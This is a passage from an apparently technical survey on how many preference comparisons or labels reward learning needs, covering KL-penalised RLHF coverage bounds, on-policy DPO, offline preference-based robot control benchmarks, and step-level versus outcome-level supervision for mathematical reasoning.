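Several recent results show that a KL penalty doesn't remove the need for coverage. Ji and colleagues study S prompts with A possible responses each, where the learner sees a noisy score for each logged response. They prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms. In terms of β, the number of samples needed is

n ≈ S × A × C / (ε × max(ε, β))

where C is the largest ratio between the best penalised policy and the reference model.

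If β is larger than ε, n grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², because the penalised objective is less sensitive to small mistakes. Suppose the best penalised policy gives two responses equal probability, and the learner's estimate of the difference between their scores is off by 0.02. At β = 0.1, its policy shifts slightly towards one response and loses about 0.0005 on the penalised objective. Without a penalty, the same error could lead the learner to choose the wrong response and lose up to 0.02.

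C remains in the formula whether β is large or small. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for general classes of reward functions, and describes coverage of the best penalised policy as necessary and sufficient. Ji and colleagues point out that that paper's upper and lower bounds use different measures of coverage, which leaves a gap between them.

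The faster rate also applies only to the penalised objective. Suppose the real target is a single response with a reference probability of 1/21,000. Its KL penalty is β × ln(21,000), or about 10β. Keeping this penalty to at most ε = 0.05 requires β ≤ 0.005, which is smaller than ε, so the formula returns to 1/ε². The same happens for any single-response target with a reference probability below 1/2.7, if the learner has to come within ε of the target's unpenalised score.

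These lower bounds assume that the learner observes scores. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for Bradley-Terry comparisons. It bounds the KL divergence between the learned policy and the best penalised policy, rather than the loss in score. In its hard problems, the best penalised policy spreads its probability almost evenly over d responses, while the reference model nearly always writes the same one. With enough data, the divergence falls no faster than C/n. Here C compares how much response features vary under the best penalised policy and under the logging policy, and it grows exponentially with the distance between those two policies' parameters.

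Coverage remains necessary when developers add noise to preference labels to protect annotators' privacy. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) proves a lower bound for this case. With a strict privacy parameter of 0.1, n noisy labels carry about as much information as 0.01n ordinary ones.

### What new comparisons change

With a fixed dataset, the logging policy stays the same however much the learner improves. In each round of on-policy DPO, by contrast, the current model generates new pairs of responses, people or another model compare them, and a DPO update produces the model for the next round.

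Kim and colleagues show that each update can improve coverage as well as the policy. Once the first batch is large enough, the updated model is closer to the best penalised policy, so its next responses are more informative. This approach needs on the order of C × ln(1/ε) comparisons in total, while any offline learner needs at least C/ε², where ε is now the distance between policy parameters. With C = 21,000 and ε = 0.05, that is about 63,000 comparisons versus 8.4 million, ignoring constants. The result assumes a one-step choice, exact Bradley-Terry labels, and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features.

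The number of comparisons needed still depends on C, because the first batch alone needs about C of them. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that any learner starting from the reference model, online or offline, may need that many before it sees a single good response. Collecting new data therefore reduces the comparisons needed for accuracy much more than those needed to make up for a poor starting point. Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on C with a sampler that chooses responses by their features and needs only two rounds. This requires a way to produce the chosen responses directly, rather than sampling from the reference model until they appear.

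Exploration can also be part of the training objective. Some offline methods add a term to DPO that raises the probability of the reference model's responses. Huang and colleagues show that if the data are only assumed to cover the target policy, this term doesn't ensure good results unless the policy class is convex, which is unrealistic for language models. They report that Xie and colleagues (2024) obtained guarantees for online learning without convexity by reversing the term's sign, so that the model favours unfamiliar responses. If such a response is bad, new comparisons can correct the mistake, which a fixed dataset cannot do.

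### How far the worst case describes real models

C_step and C_traj are exactly equal when the state is the full text, but this does not imply that a real model needs 21,000 times as many comparisons. The proof behind C_traj/ε² requires the learner to allow for one response's score being different while all other scores stay the same. Real reward models apply what they learn from some responses to others. If people have rejected thousands of rude responses, a trained reward model will probably give a new rude response a low score.

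Coefficients such as C_r, which count only errors the reward class allows, can therefore be much smaller than C_traj. Kim and colleagues note that their feature-based coefficient may be far below the largest probability ratio. No theorem here gives that coefficient's value for a large neural network, so the claim that real preference data provide good coverage in this sense is inferred from how well such models generalise.

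The summarisation experiment shows that models aligned from fixed preference data do not always generalise well. With β = 0.005 and four passes over the data, DPO's win rate fell to 0.5%, so what it learned from the recorded summaries did not carry over to the summaries it wrote. Poor coverage would explain this, but Huang and colleagues did not measure coverage, and the repeated passes may also have caused ordinary overfitting.

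Developers can estimate the relevant ratio for a particular reward model by collecting some new judgements. Suppose the reward model's typical error in score differences is 0.1 on pairs from the reference model, and it overestimates the trained model's advantage over the reference model by 0.3 on average. The ratio is then 3, and the sample size depends on its square, 9. That would be a much better guide to this reward model's reliability than a C_traj of 21,000, though a different reward model that fits the same data could have a larger ratio.

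## Do experiments show the gap that the bounds describe?

A direct test of the bounds would use the same stored runs, learning algorithm and labeller throughout, change only whether the labels describe steps or whole runs, and repeat the comparison at longer horizons. The closest experiments don't vary the horizon, and most of them also change the algorithm, the labeller or the information per label. They still show how large the gap is on particular tasks and what other factors can cause a gap.

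### Robot control with and without the true rewards

In offline control benchmarks, a simulator supplies the stored runs and the true reward for every step. Researchers can hide these rewards, train a learner on human comparisons instead, and measure its performance against that of an oracle, a learner trained on the same runs with their true rewards.

In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) used three simulated robots that have to move as fast as they can: a hopper, a walker and a cheetah-like runner. Each robot had three datasets, and for each dataset crowdsourced annotators compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments from runs that can last 1,000 steps. The learner converted these comparisons into step rewards, much as Jia and colleagues' method does, and then ran an ordinary offline algorithm.

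The table gives the average score over the nine datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100. DTR is the method that Tu and colleagues propose.

| Algorithm | How it chooses actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC | Estimated values | 51.9 |
| Decision Transformer | Imitation of high-return runs | 67.5 |
| IQL | Estimated values | 73.3 |
| QT | Both | 78.3 |
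| DTR | Both, with growing weight on values | 82.9 |

According to Tu and colleagues, DTR does about as well as the oracle, though they show the oracle's average only in a chart. The oracle had far more labels to learn from. The hopper's "medium" dataset, for example, contains a million steps, each with its own reward, compared with 2,000 answers from people. But to give those answers, people had to view 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments, or 800,000 steps in total.

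The benchmark is also an easy case. In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that its rewards are simple enough to learn a reasonably accurate reward model from a small number of comparisons. The same rule, which largely favours fast and stable movement, applies at every step, so a learner can infer a good deal about the rule from a segment's total. By contrast, the chain used to prove the H⁴ lower bound has a different hidden action to learn at each step.

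The number of comparisons needed depends on the algorithm. When Liu and colleagues cut the comparisons from 2,000 to 100 on six of these datasets, the average score fell from 64.5 to 59.4 with the CQL algorithm and from 77.9 to 65.2 with IQL. IQL's score fell from 91.0 to 59.1 on one cheetah dataset but rose from 50.8 to 56.7 on one hopper dataset. Liu and colleagues' method adds simulated runs and labels them with a reward model. With CQL, it scored 64.4 from 100 human comparisons and 63.6 from 20.

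The data are also favourable. Three of the nine datasets mix expert and weaker behaviour in equal amounts, but the expert half covers good behaviour by itself, so adding the weaker half at most doubles the step coefficient.

Another confound could exaggerate the disadvantage of trajectory feedback. The score measures the simulator's reward, but Tu and colleagues suspect that annotators want the cheetah to run differently from how the simulator rewards it for running. A learner that followed the annotators' preferences perfectly could then still score below the oracle.

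### How wrong step rewards lead to bad combinations

Offline algorithms that estimate values can join the first part of one recorded run to the second part of another if both pass through the same state. This stitching is useful when the rewards are right, but Tu and colleagues argue that it is harmful when the learner has inferred the rewards from comparisons, because overestimating a step's reward leads the learner to choose combinations that were never recorded.

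In their example, a run starts in state s1 or s2, passes through s3 or s4, and ends in s5 or s6. The learner estimates the reward for going from s4 to s5 as 3, but the true reward is 2. The other numbers in this table are illustrative and agree with the example's preferences.

| Run | Recorded? | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s3, s5 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| s1, s4, s6 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
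| s2, s4, s5 | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| s2, s4, s6 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| s1, s4, s5 | No | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Starting from s1, the learner chooses the unrecorded run and gets 2.5 instead of 3. The estimates rank the four recorded runs correctly, so the learner could predict the winner of every recorded comparison and still make this mistake.

More comparisons would fix this error, because the win rates among the four recorded runs would eventually show the differences between their returns. The return of the missing run could then be calculated as in the two-step task: 0.5 + 4 − 2 = 2.5. The error in this example therefore comes from having too few comparisons, whereas in Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues no number of comparisons is enough.

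DTR limits stitching by mostly imitating recorded runs with high returns at first, then gradually giving more weight to estimated values. The scores only partly support the diagnosis. If stitching on estimated rewards did more harm than good, the Decision Transformer, which does little stitching, should beat the algorithms that rely on estimated values, but it beats TD3BC and loses to IQL.

A second component of DTR, which rescales the estimated rewards to make differences between steps more visible, shows why a fair comparison with the oracle is difficult. Without this rescaling, DTR's average falls from 82.9 to 80.3, but Tu and colleagues report that the same rescaling makes performance significantly worse with the true rewards. Running one fixed algorithm on both kinds of label would therefore favour one of them. With the labels held fixed, changing the algorithm moved the average by 31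 points, much more than the reported difference between DTR and the oracle.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to measuring sample complexity because it counts the comparisons needed to bring the loss down to 20 points on a scale of 100. When comparing the pairs of stored trajectories it was most uncertain about, the learner needed 71 comparisons for the cheetah and 642 for a simulation of sepsis treatment. With simulated trajectories, it needed 50 and 225. The experiments include a policy trained with the true reward function as a ceiling, but they don't count how many observed step rewards would reach the same target, so they give no ratio between the two kinds of feedback.

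The same paper varies coverage on a small task. Learning needs more comparisons when the stored behaviour is further from the optimal policy, as the bounds predict. The exception is data from a fully optimal policy, where coverage is perfect but the runs are too similar for comparisons to reveal much about reward.

### Marking the steps of mathematical solutions

For language models, researchers usually call step labels process supervision and trajectory labels outcome supervision. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that Uesato and colleagues compared the two in 2022 on grade-school mathematics and found similar final performance. The 2023 study used harder problems, a stronger model and much more human feedback, and found a clear advantage for step labels.

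Reward models were trained on either step labels or outcome labels to pick the best of many solutions written by a fixed language model. In the larger experiment, annotators labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The resulting reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidate solutions each, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcome labels and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

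Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not like for like. The outcome-trained model learned from about ten times as many solutions. The solutions also differed, because the annotators mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had scored highly. The outcome labels came from an automatic check of the final answer, which passes solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

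Lightman and colleagues removed these differences in a smaller experiment. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labelled each set in three ways: each step with the large reward model, each outcome with the same model, and each outcome by checking the final answer. They trained a small reward model on each version and tested how often it picked a correct solution from 500. Training on step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Training on the large model's outcome labels gave noticeably better results than training on final-answer checks.

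This is the cleanest comparison here of the two kinds of label on language models, because one model supplies both kinds for the same solutions. The step labels still necessarily carry more information. They stop at the first mistake, so they add nothing for a correct solution, but they show where a wrong one first fails. The reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, which is the all-success rule. Locating the first mistake helped little in the 30-step all-success task, where nearly every run failed early. A language model that often gets far into a solution sometimes makes its first mistake late, and the location of a late mistake is much more useful.

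The two outcome-labelled versions use labels of the same granularity but different quality. Training on final-answer checks gave the worse result, even though the test also graded solutions by their final answers. The large model had learned from human step labels, so even its outcome labels drew on step-by-step judgements.

The experiment is also far from the exponential cases. Picking one solution out of 500 makes any given solution at most 500 times as likely as before, however long it is. So for a given problem, the resulting policy's C_traj relative to the model that generated the solutions is at most 500. Training that model further could have produced much larger ratios, but Lightman and colleagues did not do this.

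They measured an advantage for step labels over outcome labels at an equal number of solutions, using one training method for each kind of label. Jia and colleagues argue that such gaps may come from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcome labels, since they prove that learning from outcome labels needs only polynomially more trajectories. The experiment can't settle this, because a better method might extract more information from the same outcome labels.

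### Learning to find mistakes from outcomes alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues describe such a method in a September 2026 preprint, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They train a language model to judge solutions by writing out its reasoning, labelling each step as valid or not, and then predicting whether the answer is correct. The model writes several judgements of each solution, and each judgement gets a reward based only on its final prediction, 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the text of the more successful judgements more likely, including their step labels, which nobody has checked.

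The method, TIPS, used 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. Fan and colleagues tested it on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The scores below combine accuracy on solutions with and without errors. Every row starts from the same four-billion-parameter language model.

| Training method | Labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
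| None, prompted to judge | None | 63.8 |
| ImplicitPRM | 3,200 outcomes | 26.7 |
| ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV | 3,200 outcomes | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 outcomes | 45.3 |
| SCAN | Automatically estimated step labels | 61.7 |
| TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |

With the same number of outcome labels and the same starting model, the score ranges from 26.7 to 77.7 depending on the algorithm. Giving the older methods about 60 times as many labels closes less than half of that gap. This is good evidence that a poor result from outcome labels can be due to the algorithm. TIPS also raised the score of a version of the starting model built for longer reasoning from 60.3 to 85.2.

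This result is weaker evidence that outcome labels can match accurate step labels. SCAN labels each step by generating continuations from it and checking whether they reach the correct answer. No person judged the steps, and a continuation can recover from a wrong step. A model trained on human step labels scored 56.5, but it started from a different language model and was trained differently. The missing experiment would train the same model to reason and judge in the same way, but with reliable step labels instead of outcome labels.

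The starting model could already do much of the work of checking mathematics, so 3,200 is not the sample complexity of learning to do it from nothing. When choosing among eight solutions, the model picked a correct one 71.6% of the time on average before training and 72.8% after training with TIPS. The reasoning version improved from 72.8% to 73.3%.

Fan and colleagues explain the effect with an inequality. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the model represents before it starts reasoning. Then

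information in Z about Y, given R ≥ H(D given R) − h(error rate) − H(D given Y and R)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and h is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability. Suppose the outcome looks like a coin toss before the reasoning, the final predictions are wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels fully determine the outcome. The reasoning must then carry at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits about the step labels.

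Because the outcome is either yes or no, the right-hand side of the inequality is at most one bit. Locating a single mistake among ten equally likely steps takes 3.3 bits. The inequality therefore guarantees only that good reasoning reflects whether a solution contains a mistake, not where the mistake is. The ability to locate the mistake must have another source, most plausibly a habit of checking steps in order that the model acquired before this training.

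Two other results fit that reading. Training raised the model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points with reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when the model had to output its labels without reasoning. One older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept improving at predicting outcomes while its ability to find mistakes peaked early and then declined.

The gains are also smaller outside mathematics, on runs in which a language model uses tools to answer questions or complete tasks. Training on 2,905 outcome-labelled runs raised the average accuracy at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points for three models, from starting levels of 41.5% to 43.7%. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to failures that have no clearly wrong step, such as an action the model never took or evidence it never gathered.

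### When step labels are worth their cost

None of these experiments holds labelling effort fixed. If labelling every step of a run takes m times as much effort as labelling the run once, step labels save effort only if they reduce the number of runs by more than a factor of m.

On the 20-step chain described earlier, a simple learner needed 400 runs with step rewards, 8,000 with the sum of those rewards, and 160,000 with a pass-or-fail label. If m is 20, the step rewards for 400 runs cost as much as 8,000 trajectory labels. Learning from step rewards then costs the same as learning from sums and a twentieth as much as learning from pass-or-fail labels, so the saving depends on how noisy the trajectory label is.

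In practice, m can be far from the number of steps. Annotators in the larger experiment of Lightman and colleagues gave about 11 labels per solution. But without an answer key, annotators have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking that mistake takes little extra effort. This is partly why Lightman and colleagues stopped their step labels at the first mistake. In that case m is close to 1, and almost any reduction in the number of solutions needed favours step labels.

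The mathematics problems in both language-model studies have answer keys, so a computer can check final answers at almost no cost, and m becomes very large. The same money could then buy far more outcome labels than step labels, so the advantage per solution that Lightman and colleagues found for step labels might disappear per dollar. However, their larger experiment already gave the outcome-trained model about ten times as many solutions, and the gap did not close.

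The number of labels needed also depends on which solutions are labelled. Lightman and colleagues estimate that concentrating on convincing wrong solutions made step labels about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random. They tested this only for step labels, so it is unclear how much a similar choice would improve the efficiency of outcome labels.

TIPS replaces annotators' time with computation. Its judgements averaged about 1,830 tokens at the end of training, compared with 48 when the model gave labels without reasoning. People may still have to check the results. In a sample of 60 solutions, two annotators found that the model had correctly located the first mistake in 47 and also correctly explained it in 38.
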